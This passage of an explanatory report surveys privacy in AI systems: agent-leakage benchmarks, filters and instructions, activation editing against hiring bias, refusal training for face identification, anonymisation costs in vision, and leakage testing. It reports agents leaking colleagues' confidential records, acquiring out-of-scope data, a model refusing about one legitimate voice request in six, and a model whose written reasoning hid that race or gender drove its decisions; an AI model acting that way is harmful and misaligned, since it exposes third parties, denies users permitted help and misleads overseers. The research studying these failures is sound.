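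Agents have since become much better at finishing tasks, but many still disclose too much. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with messages, a calendar and to-do lists. On average, the agents leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into a status update for a colleague of their manager.

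In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in October. The agents completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, leaked information in the fewest tasks (32.5%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked it in the most (94.4%). In one example, a recruiter asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found a sensitive record from the candidate's background check and included it in the update.

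Both benchmarks are stress tests. Their creators searched for scenarios in which other agents leaked and kept those, so the rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use. Comparisons within each benchmark are more informative:

- Agents that are good at tasks are not reliably careful. In Goel and Gurevych's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro included the necessary information in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 81.2% and 13.7%.
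- The software around the model matters. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of Guo and colleagues' tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent program, 11 points more than in Claude Code.
- Agents mostly protect what looks like a secret. They leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A colleague's holiday plans are therefore much less safe than her card number.
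- One clean run is weak evidence. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

These figures cover only what agents disclose, so they would miss an agent that reads a colleague's medical note and never mentions it. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) also measures what agents acquire, which is closer to the question of withholding. All ten agents in its tests acquired data outside the scope of their task, at rates from 6.8% to 52%, and the agents that completed more tasks generally acquired more of it.

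### Filters and instructions

Two of these studies also tested remedies. Zharmagambetov and colleagues used a language model to filter the material before the agent read it, used one to check the agent's output, and added a privacy instruction with worked examples. Goel and Gurevych tried three privacy instructions and a separate model that edited each message before it was sent.

| Test | Remedy | Leaks (%) | Task success (%) |
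|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 36.2 | 45.5 |
| | Filter the input | 14.2 | 42.7 |
| | Filter the output | 14.6 | 41.5 |
| | Instruction with examples | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Goel and Gurevych, average of three models | None | 37.7 | 63.3 |
| | Filter the output | 10.2 | 22.5 |
| | Three privacy instructions | 12.5–15.4 | 79–86 |

Filtering the input is the only remedy in the table that withholds anything from the agent. In Zharmagambetov and colleagues' figures, it cut leaks by more than half and reduced task success less than the other remedies did, although they call it ineffective. The instruction prevented more leaks, perhaps partly because it came with worked examples, while the filter was just GPT-4o asked to minimise the data. But the agent still read everything when given the instruction, so the lower leak rate offers little reassurance to a designer who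 worries about what an agent might do with the information, and not just about what it repeats.

Goel and Gurevych's results are more favourable to instructions. The most helpful instruction was to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that recipient, before writing anything. It made the messages more useful and more discreet. The output filter did badly because it had no information about the task and deleted things the recipient needed. AirGapAgent's minimiser receives the task, so that failure isn't evidence against it. But neither 2026 study puts a minimiser in front of its agents, so it is hard to say how well one would work with them.

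Instructions not to use information also fail predictably. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang et al., 2026) found that web agents often disclosed information they could reach but had no permission to use, including details of users' relatives and contacts. Where designers can remove an agent's access to a source, doing so is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

### Editing what the model represents

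Some attributes can't be removed from the input without also removing useful information. A résumé without a name may still indicate gender or race by listing a women's football team or a historically Black college, and deleting those lines would delete much of what the employer wants to know. An alternative is to let the model read the résumé and then change what the model computes from it.

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and updates the list at each layer. These lists, called activations, can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space. For example, points for text about women might tend to lie further along some direction than points for text about men. Affine concept editing moves every point to the same position along such a direction without otherwise moving it.

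Suppose there were only two dimensions. Résumés with names common among Black applicants have an average activation of (7, 5), and those with names common among white applicants average (1, −3). The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so the direction separating the groups is u = (0.6, 0.8). A point's component along u, written v·u, is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The group averages have components of 8.2 and −1.8, and the midpoint between them is b = 3.2. The edit replaces each activation v with

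v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Two résumés that are identical except for the name might have activations of (11, 2) and (5, −6). Their components along u are 8.2 and −1.8, which are 5 above and 5 below the midpoint. The edit subtracts 5u, or (3, 4), from the first and adds it to the second. Both end up at (8, −2), so the rest of the computation can no longer treat them differently. A résumé with different qualifications, at (7, 5), moves to (4, 1). Its component along u now matches the other two, but it remains distinct from them because the edit does not change information in other directions.

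In a real model, changing the name on a résumé doesn't always shift the activations by exactly the difference between the group averages, so the edit leaves matched pairs close together rather than identical. The edit also removes only the component along the chosen direction, and the model may represent the same attribute in other directions.

### Testing the edit on job applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this method to hiring. They first tested whether instructions alone would prevent bias. Models read real résumés, with names changed to signal race and gender, and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompts contained little other context, the warnings worked, and interview rates were nearly equal across groups.

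The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and careers-page text about its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap between Black and white candidates was 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, a smaller model.

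Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text caused them, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but adding the instruction about the top 10% brought it back. An employer who tested one version of a prompt would therefore have learned little about the gaps under another version.

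They then edited the activations at every layer and for every piece of text. For both race and gender, they computed the group averages from a separate set of invented scenarios and rescaled the difference between them so that numbers that naturally vary a lot would not dominate it. The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases.

The edit also worked on a cue that was not a name. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap, although its directions came from other data. Deleting names would not have helped here, because there were none. (Testing for such proxies is a subject of its own.)

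The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In preliminary tests, a cruder edit that sets the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks edited only those four models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their method needs access to activations, so an employer that rents a closed model over the internet cannot apply it itself. The tests covered two racial groups and two genders, and most didn't include detailed job descriptions. Equal interview rates also don't prove that the model has stopped representing race, and Karvonen and Marks did not set out to remove every such association. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, which they cite, used a different method on two small models.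 It roughly halved the bias but generalized poorly to new prompts.

### How widely a model spreads the attribute

Editing along one direction works best if the model represents an attribute mostly in one place. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, January 2026) suggests that models often don't. The study searched three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for individual neurons that respond to cues about race and ethnicity, and found these responses spread over many neurons. Some neurons were associated with explicit labels such as "Asian", others with countries, languages or surnames, and the pattern differed between models.

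Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that gave only indirect cues, such as a need for a Russian interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. When the researchers strongly pushed neurons linked to explicit labels in the opposite direction, the models stopped making their most common error on the cases they had got wrong. Doing the same to neurons linked to indirect cues left some of those errors. Stronger interventions made the models less stable, and at the highest setting 63% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were unusable.

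The study did not test affine concept editing, which shifts whole activations at every layer instead of a few chosen neurons near the end. Its models also had to name the patient's race, whereas a hiring model is supposed to ignore race. The study still gives designers a reason for caution, because a direction learned from names may miss some indirect cues if models handle an explicit label and an interpreter's language partly through different neurons. The college result shows that such a direction can capture one indirect cue, but a hospital or employer would have to test the cues in its own records.

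### Training a model not to say who someone is

Vision-language models can learn to recognise well-known people from captioned photographs, and their developers have mostly tried to stop them from naming those people. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, to refuse to identify people. In the model's system card, a report on its risks and safety tests published in September 2023, OpenAI reported that the model's accuracy at identifying celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees from photographs fell to 0%. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions about a person that neither the image nor the text supports, and reported that the model refused all such requests in internal tests.

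The card left some questions open, including whether a model should name a famous historical figure such as Alan Turing and whether blind users should get special consideration. Bosworth also cited blind users when he defended face recognition in Meta's glasses.

The standing instructions that Anthropic published for its Claude models in August 2024 required Claude to behave as if it were "completely face blind". Claude could describe a picture and discuss a person whom the user had named, but it should not confirm that the picture showed that person. Standing instructions are text that the developer puts before each conversation, so they are even easier to change than training.

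A model can also refuse too much. Identifying someone from a name badge or caption is legitimate, but a model that refuses whenever a face is visible can't do it. OpenAI measured both kinds of error for voices in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. The model was supposed to refuse to identify a speaker by voice, but still name the source of a famous quotation that someone read aloud. The released version refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% in an early version, and complied with 83% of those it should have complied with, up from 70%. It still failed to help with about one legitimate request in six. A designer choosing a model for images needs both numbers for faces, measured on the current version, because a model that refuses nearly everything would also have a low rate of identification.

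Refusing to name people is also separate from refusing to describe their traits. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) asked three open vision-language models direct questions about the age, gender, race, eye colour or weight of people in photographs. LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL 9.0% and InternVL3 53.7%. Refusal rates can therefore vary widely between models that accept the same pictures, though these models are fairly old and the results don't show how often the leading closed models refuse.

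Models also mention people's traits without being asked about them. A model asked to describe a picture may say that it shows a young Asian woman with brown eyes. Xing and colleagues found that the direction in models' activations that corresponds to leaving such details out is almost at right angles to the one that corresponds to refusing direct questions. Training a model to refuse questions about race may therefore do little to stop it from mentioning race unprompted, so a test should include both direct questions and open-ended requests.

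The researchers' remedy makes small changes to a photograph's pixels so that a model is less likely to disclose the traits of people in it. This raised refusals of direct questions to 72.7%, 56.7% and 85.7% in the three models, and cut mentions of traits in descriptions by between 60% and 86%. The models also became worse at answering unrelated questions. In the description tests, InternVL3's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 60.6% to 45.5%. Someone could use this method before posting a picture online, but it doesn't remove the traits from the picture.

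### When the attribute is still in the input

Editing a language model's activations and training it to refuse both leave the attribute in its input, so neither method strictly withholds the attribute. This affects how much a designer can rely on them.

A model's failure to mention an attribute is poor evidence that the attribute didn't affect its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model wrote out its reasoning each time but never mentioned either attribute. An employer who read those explanations would have found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the employer would have to change only the candidate's apparent race or gender and compare the decisions.

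Information in the input can also reach other software, as pictures from Meta's glasses reached PimEyes. An edited hiring model might pass a résumé to a second, unedited model, such as one that schedules interviews. A designer would have to apply the same protection to every component that receives the data, whereas a field removed at the start reaches none of them.

The operator also keeps the data, along with the legal duties and risk of theft that come with it. It can switch off an edit to the model's activations or loosen a refusal policy without collecting anything new. A customer would have trouble noticing the change. An employer, for example, can check which fields it sends to a supplier but not what the supplier does to the activations.

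Leaving the attribute in the input also has advantages. For example, an agent that reads about a colleague's bereavement can word an email more kindly without mentioning the death. An employer with access to the model's activations could also combine the methods when hiring. It could first remove names and dates of birth, which is easy, and then edit the activations to reduce the influence of the colleges and clubs it wants to keep in the input.

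## Measuring the performance that is lost

Estimates of how much usefulness a system loses when third-party attributes are withheld range from nothing measurable to almost all of it. Most of the measurements come from computer vision, where researchers blur, mask or replace the people in standard image datasets and test how well models still work. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Before relying on a result, a designer needs to know which images the model was trained on, which it was tested on, and what the researchers compared it with.

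Many of the results concern detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. A detector that reports only its highest-confidence boxes has high precision and low recall. Average precision (AP) combines the two across all confidence thresholds into a score from 0 to 100. The usual version also requires boxes to fit tightly, so a score of 38 can be respectable on difficult images.

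### Training on anonymised images or running on them

A company can anonymise the images that train a model, the images the model receives in use, or both. He, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection*, tested every combination on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They blurred the faces that a face detector found and measured AP for people:

| Training images | Run on original images | Run on blurred images |
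|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| Blurred | 52.5 | 52.4 |

The right-hand column shows the performance lost if a deployed system will never receive faces. The loss is 52.5 − 51.5 = 1.0 point if the designer keeps the existing model, and 52.5 − 52.4 = 0.1 points if the designer retrains it on blurred images. The bottom-left figure shows whether a company can build a good detector without storing anyone's face. Like differentially private training, not storing faces protects only the people in the training images.

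Much of the published evidence concerns training. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) lists four earlier studies that compared several anonymisation methods. Three of them trained models on anonymised images and tested them on originals. The fourth ran models on anonymised images without retraining them.

### Baselines and repeated runs

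The protected and unprotected versions should use the same model, training procedure and test images. Scores can also vary by chance, because a model starts from random values and receives its training examples in random order. Researchers therefore train each version several times with different random seeds to measure this variation.

Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *R-LiViT*, did this with street images from three intersections in Germany. They blurred 5,122 faces, licence plates and other identifying marks by hand, then trained three detectors on each version of the images, with three seeds. These are the AP scores for people, with the standard deviation across seeds:

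| Detector | Original training images | Anonymised training images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.65 ± 0.12 | 37.55 ± 0.08 |
| YOLOv8 | 34.59 ± 0.17 | 34.67 ± 0.20 |
| RT-DETR | 31.88 ± 0.99 | 31.29 ± 0.21 |

For the first two detectors, any loss is probably no more than a few tenths of a point. RT-DETR's scores varied by about a point between runs on identical data, so its result can't rule out a loss of that size. The camera was 4.5 metres up and most people were far away, so blurring changed little of each image. Every test used original images, so the study doesn't measure how much performance is lost when faces are blurred in a live camera feed.

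Without repeated runs, odd results are hard to interpret. In *Unsafe2Safe*, Dinh and Jin (2026) used an image generator to rewrite the parts of photographs that showed private information, then trained a model to answer questions about images. The model's accuracy on original images was 60.6% after training on the originals and 70.9% after training on one rewritten version. Removing information is unlikely to explain a gain of ten points, but the paper gives only one figure per version, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain is due to chance.

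### Why face blurring often costs little

*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test of face blurring. ImageNet is a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. The researchers found faces in 17% of the pictures, then trained and tested 15 neural networks on original and blurred versions, three times each. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a network's top five guesses. Blurring lowered average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and covering faces with a grey patch lowered it by 0.7.

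Such a small loss is unsurprising, because most of the pictures had no face to blur and only three categories were of people. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, show how much the choice of images matters. They applied the same blur to three datasets, trained on the results with three seeds, and tested on originals:

| Dataset | People with an altered face | Task | AP, original | AP, blurred |
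|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (driving) | 7% | Outlining people | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 25% | Outlining people | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| COCO (everyday photos) | 64% | Locating joints | 65.2 | 53.5 |

In BDD100K, 93% of the people appeared unchanged in the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how much performance a detector loses when it can't use faces. The different task in COCO doesn't explain the whole gap between the results. When Hukkelås and Lindseth trained a model to outline people in COCO, masking faces still reduced its performance at finding people by 6.7%.

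They suspect that when most people in the training images have blurred faces, a detector learns to treat the blur as a sign of a person and then does worse on ordinary pictures. The loss might be smaller in a product that also runs on blurred images. He and colleagues found no such loss on COCO, and it is unclear why. One possible reason is that their face detector found faces in only about half of the pictures containing people, which left plenty of unblurred people to learn from.

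Anonymisation software can also blur things that aren't faces. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) compares several programs on 3,203 driving images. One of them, UrbanAnonymizer, blurred more than 14 regions per image that matched no labelled face. The paper's own program blurred about two per image and still protected more of the real faces (97.8% against 82.1%). A designer could therefore reduce unnecessary blurring by using a better face detector, without leaving more faces exposed.

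### When the task needs what the blur removes

Buettner and colleagues also ran an existing pose estimator on driving images before and after blurring heads, which is closer to what happens in a deployed system. They scored how well the two sets of poses agreed, with 100% meaning that blurring changed nothing. Agreement was 54.1% on their own recordings and 39.9% on a public dataset. Agreement rose to 79.6% and 68.3% when they replaced the blurred heads with synthetic ones in the same position.

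The score of 54.1% on the first dataset may mean that the estimator lost little besides the heads, rather than that blurring ruined almost half of the poses. The estimator locates 17 points on each body, and five of them (the nose, eyes and ears) are on the head. If blurring ruined those five and left the other 12 unchanged, the similarity between the two poses would be 12/17, or about 0.71. The score averages over ten pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95, and 0.71 clears five of them, which gives 50%. The lower score on the public dataset suggests that blurring disturbed more than the heads there.

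Whether this matters depends on the task. A robot can detect someone stepping off a kerb without locating their nose, but a car must detect which way a pedestrian's head is turned to predict whether they have noticed it.

The method of hiding faces also affects how much performance is lost. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) compared blurring, pixelation, pixelation with added noise, and black boxes. Models trained on blurred images did best and those trained on images with black boxes did worst, particularly at estimating poses. However, the researchers could partly reverse the blur produced by common software, so blurring may preserve performance partly because it removes little information. Pixelation with large enough blocks was only slightly worse for most tasks, and they could not reliably reverse it.

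Losses are much larger in image retrieval, where a system searches a database for the pictures most similar to a new one. Chen and colleagues studied this for a German state police force, whose investigators compare suspicious documents with past cases. They measured how closely the search results matched those from before anonymisation, with 100 meaning a perfect match:

| Images in the database | Pixelated | Blurred | Masked |
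|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits, faces hidden | 73.2 | 67.3 | 31.0 |
| Police documents, all text, codes and faces hidden | 65.7 | 50.8 | 43.2 |
| Scanned office documents, a quarter of text areas hidden | 71.5 | 85.4 | 55.4 |
| Scanned office documents, all text areas hidden | 34.6 | 50.5 | 28.0 |

Retraining on anonymised images rarely helped. That comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the original model's own search results served as the answer key.

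The loss in performance on the office documents depended on the task. Blurring all of the text instead of a quarter of it lowered the retrieval score from 85.4 to 50.5. But when Chen and colleagues used the same model to sort the documents by type, accuracy was 67.8% in both cases. A letter keeps its layout even when its text is unreadable, and the layout is enough for sorting. Finding the one past case that resembles a new forgery depends on much smaller differences.

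### Replacing whole bodies

Clothes, build and gait can identify someone whose face is hidden, so some designers prefer to hide the whole body. This reduces performance far more than hiding only the face. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's tests on Cityscapes, average precision for people fell from 35.0 to 2.1 when they blurred bodies in the training images, and to 20.3 when they instead used DeepPrivacy2 to replace each person with a generated one.

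A newer generator does better, but at a price. Zwick, Klemp and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured how well a model's outline of people overlapped with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.836 after training on original images, 0.624 with DeepPrivacy2 and 0.770 with their own method. In a separate test, recognition software correctly matched 94.4% of the original pictures of people, 40.8% of DeepPrivacy2's and 67.8% of theirs. Much of the improvement may come from keeping more of the original person. (They also report that blurring whole bodies improved the overlap to 0.898, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total loss that Hukkelås and Lindseth found.)

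Replacing a body can also erase what the person is carrying or wearing. *Computer Vision with Anonymized Data* (Weiss, Bonenberger and Schneider, 2025) shows examples in which DeepPrivacy2 removed a tennis ball, a tie and a book. If the book is gone but its label remains, a detector that correctly reports no book is scored as having missed one, so Weiss and colleagues corrected the labels on a small set of 79 anonymised frames. This makes the detector's score fairer, but a designer should still count the lost book as a loss from anonymisation if the product needs to detect books.

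### What an average can hide

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. A designer adds a privacy filter that makes no difference to anyone else but makes wheelchair users harder to detect:

| Pedestrians detected | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 9,405 of 9,900 (95%) | 9,405 of 9,900 (95%) |
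| All | 9,495 of 10,000 (94.95%) | 9,455 of 10,000 (94.55%) |

The system now misses half of all wheelchair users, but overall recall falls by only 0.4 points, which many reports would call negligible. The change in the average equals the group's share multiplied by the group's own loss, here 1% × 40 points, so the same loss in a rarer group would affect the average even less.

A small drop in the average can hide a much larger drop for some classes. In the ImageNet study, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points, but accuracy fell by 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas, because people wear or hold these objects over their faces. On Cityscapes, using DeepPrivacy2 to replace bodies lowered the average score across all object classes from 36.7 to 34.6, but the score for people fell from 35.0 to 20.3.

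Breaking results down by group can also raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that face blurring lowered accuracy for Eskimo dogs by 12.8 points and raised it for Siberian huskies by 16.9 when they counted only a network's first guess. Most of those pictures contained no human face. The breeds look so alike that the networks' choice between them was close to arbitrary. The changes almost disappeared when the researchers counted the top five guesses. A designer who finds a large loss for one group should check it with another measure and more random seeds.

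The test set also needs enough cases from small groups. If a detector finds all 20 wheelchair users in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 60 cases without a miss to bring that limit down to 5%. An ordinary street recording may contain only a few wheelchair users, so the designer will probably have to collect more examples.

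The near-zero results above don't show whether the same holds for children or disabled pedestrians, because the datasets don't distinguish them from other people. R-LiViT labels every human as "person", and COCO has no category for a child, a wheelchair or a white cane.

### Children near a car

Pedestrian detectors already miss children more often than adults. The difference was about 20 percentage points across the eight detectors that Li, Chen and colleagues tested on driving images in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). Any further loss from a privacy filter would come on top of that gap, so the designer should measure recall for children separately, with and without the filter.

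Like the delivery robot, a car could rely on a pedestrian's height and speed instead of a child's exact age. It would sometimes brake unnecessarily for a short adult, which is a minor error, but it might take no extra care around a tall twelve-year-old. Face blurring leaves height and movement intact, so it seems unlikely to do much harm here, although that is a guess until someone tests it on children.

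Replacing the colour camera with a less revealing sensor is riskier. Mirlach and colleagues compared colour and thermal images from the same intersections. With YOLOv8, average recall for people was as follows:

| | Colour | Thermal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 46.4 | 33.4 | 50.4 |
| Night | 37.8 | 31.8 | 45.3 |

Using only the thermal camera lowered performance by 13 points during the day and six at night. Part of this loss may be due to resolution, because the thermal camera recorded only about a third as many pixels. Combining the cameras gave the best recall, so a designer could keep the colour camera for detection, blur faces in its images, and add the thermal camera to recover some of the performance lost to blurring.

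### Wheelchairs and white canes

A wheelchair is large and has a distinctive shape, so a coarse signal may be enough to recognize one. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (2017), Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues built a system that uses depth images to distinguish people who are walking unaided, using crutches, using a walking frame, sitting in a wheelchair or being pushed in one. The robot can then give people with mobility aids more room or time, though it still receives some information about their health.

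White canes are harder to detect because they are thin. If a camera shrinks a scene five metres wide to 112 pixels across, each pixel covers about 4.5 centimetres, and a cane one or two centimetres thick mostly disappears. Software that replaces bodies might also erase the cane, as it erased the tie and the book, and leave what looks like a sighted pedestrian. Blurring only the face should preserve the cane. A designer could also run a cane detector on the original image inside the camera and pass on only a flag meaning "give this person more time". The flag discloses less than the picture, but the detector's recall needs testing too.

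### Distress and descriptions for blind users

A depth image or a stick figure might be enough to recognise someone who has collapsed, because the position of their body shows it. Someone sitting still in pain may show it only in their face, and a blur removes that. Buettner and colleagues' face generator receives the position of the head and its main points but not the expression, so it could give a crying pedestrian a calm face. None of the anonymisation studies discussed here measured how often a system still recognises distress.

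Descriptions of people for a blind user are difficult to score because one scene can be described acceptably in many ways. *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers about original photographs with their answers about obscured ones. On average, the answers were 75% similar in meaning after blurring and 74% after masking, with larger losses on questions about traits such as gender and interests. But similarity is a poor measure of usefulness. "A boy is waiting at the kerb" and "a man is waiting at the kerb" are very similar sentences, but the difference could matter a great deal to the listener.

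*Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) used questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs. Human raters judged masking only the high-risk parts of a private object nearly as effective as masking the whole object (3.9 against 4.2 on average). Partial masking also leaves more of the picture for a model to describe. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they asked the models only whether each question was answerable. A model can call a question answerable and still answer it wrongly, and a blind user may have no way to notice.

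Synthetic people make that problem worse. In one comparison by Dinh and Jin, a vision-language model labelled 80% of the people it identified in the original photographs as white, but only 57% after DeepPrivacy2 replaced them. An assistant working from the altered pictures would describe the synthetic people instead of the real ones.

Many useful descriptions need only coarse information, such as how many people are nearby, how far away they are, and whether one of them is facing the user or holding out a hand. A stick figure with a distance attached could supply most of this. It could not name the people a blind user knows, which is the request Bosworth described. An average over all questions could hide the complete loss of that function, so a designer should have blind users try both versions on tasks the users choose, and should report the results for each kind of task.

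## Testing whether the attribute can still be inferred

A designer who has given up some performance to withhold an attribute should check that the system can't still infer it. Reading through the remaining data isn't enough, because models pick up patterns that people miss. A more reliable check is a leakage test, in which the designer acts as an attacker and tries to infer the attribute from what the system still receives.

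### How to run a leakage test

Suppose an employer removes names, photographs and dates of birth from résumés before a screening model reads them, and wants to know whether the applicants' sex can still be inferred.

1. Name the attribute and decide how to score it. Here it could be the sex that applicants reported on a separate form. A good result for sex is no evidence about ethnicity, so each attribute needs its own test.
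2. Give the attacker everything the system receives. The attacker is usually another model, which predicts the attribute. It should get the full text, the layout and any file properties, not a summary of them.
3. Train the attacker on separate data. It should learn from redacted résumés of known sex, and the employer should score it on applicants it has never encountered. An employer who tries several attackers should choose between them on a third set of applicants, because the one that does best on the final set may just have been lucky.
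4. Compare the attacker with guessing. If 80% of applicants are men, an attacker that always answers "man" is right 80% of the time. The employer should also run the attack on unredacted résumés, because an attacker that fails even there is too weak to be informative.
5. Repeat with stronger attackers. A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed.

The test needs examples labelled with the attribute. To test for ethnicity, an employer in the EU would also have to meet the legal conditions for using sensitive data.

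Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, so researchers often report other measures. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the possible answers. The attacker that always answers "man" has an F1 of 0.889 for men and 0 for women, so its macro-F1 is 0.444. AUC is the chance that the attacker gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman than to a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

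### Why deleting a field is rarely enough

Information theory gives a precise meaning to the idea that an attribute is gone. Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

Here A is the attribute and X is what the system receives. H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute beforehand, and H(A | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero only if X and A are statistically independent, in which case knowing X doesn't help anyone guess A.

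Suppose half of the applicants for a job are Filipino. The employer deletes the ethnicity field but keeps the list of languages. Four-fifths of the Filipino applicants list Tagalog, and nobody else does. Before anyone reads a résumé, the uncertainty about an applicant's ethnicity is 1 bit. The 40% of applicants who list Tagalog are all Filipino, so no uncertainty remains about them. Among the other 60%, one in six is Filipino, which leaves 0.65 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the list of languages removes 0.61 bits of the original uncertainty. An attacker who answers "Filipino" whenever Tagalog appears, and "not Filipino" otherwise, is right 90% of the time.

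If a later component computes a result Z from X alone, then I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X), by the data-processing inequality. A more capable model can make the information about the attribute A in X easier to use, but it cannot add any. So if X is independent of A, no future model can recover A from X alone.

The inequality fails if the later component has another source of information about the same person, such as a search tool or a second photograph. General knowledge, such as the fact that people speak Tagalog in the Philippines, does not make it fail. That knowledge gives the model no extra information about this applicant, but the model can use it to interpret the information it receives.

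Deleting a field removes only one copy of the information. Sex, age and ethnicity influence where people live, what they study and how they spend their weekends, so the rest of a record usually contains traces of them. To bring the mutual information between the attribute and the remaining record to zero, a designer would have to delete or scramble all of those traces, including many that are needed for the task.

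Nobody can calculate mutual information directly for something as complicated as a video, so designers test whether attackers can infer the attribute. If an attacker predicts an evenly split attribute with two values at 90% accuracy, at least 0.53 bits of information about it remain. A failed attack doesn't limit how much information could remain. Mutual information is also an average, so a dataset can have very little of it and still expose the one person in it who uses a wheelchair.

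### Maps from household robots

In September, *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) applied this kind of test to the maps a household robot might send to a cloud service. Although the private facts in the study are about homes, not people, the paper shows clearly how a leakage test can go wrong.

The experiment used 120 simulated household scenes, with 80 for training attackers, 20 for choosing between them and 20 for testing. The robot withheld its camera images and object labels and exported only a map of the free floor space. One version of the map gave real positions and distances. Another rescaled the floor plan, which removed its true size and position but kept its shape. The third showed only which points were connected. With all three, the robot reached its destination every time, by equally short routes.

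| | Linked to its home | Room type inferred (macro-F1) | Private objects inferred (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with real distances | 97% | 0.736 | 0.928 |
| Map with connections only | 78% | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Rescaled map | 53% | 0.479 | 0.412 |
| Guessing | 5% | 0.100 | 0.444 |

"Linked to its home" means that the attacker matched a distorted copy of a map to the original among 20 maps. The robot didn't visit the home again to make the copy, so these figures don't show how often someone could re-identify a real home.

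The map with only connections leaves out more than the rescaled map, yet the attackers did better with it. By the data-processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the rooms, because anyone could derive it from the rescaled map, which keeps the connections too. For room type and private objects, the difference must come from how well the attackers happened to do on 20 homes. When Xu and Ayday repeated the navigation test on 120 other simulated houses, the order reversed for linking, at 57% for the rescaled map and 50% for the one with only connections. The map with real distances was the easiest to link both times.

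The private-object figure for that map shows why the attacker needs everything the system receives. An earlier attack that used only part of the exported map had a macro-F1 of 0.405, below the 0.444 from guessing, so a designer would have concluded that the map revealed nothing about private objects. The score rose to 0.928 when the attacker could also use the full layout and the distances between points. The estimate is rough because there were only 20 test homes, but even the bottom of its 95% interval (0.722 to 1) is well above guessing. Xu and Ayday checked 33 combinations of export and attack, and in 26 of them the original attack had ignored some available information.

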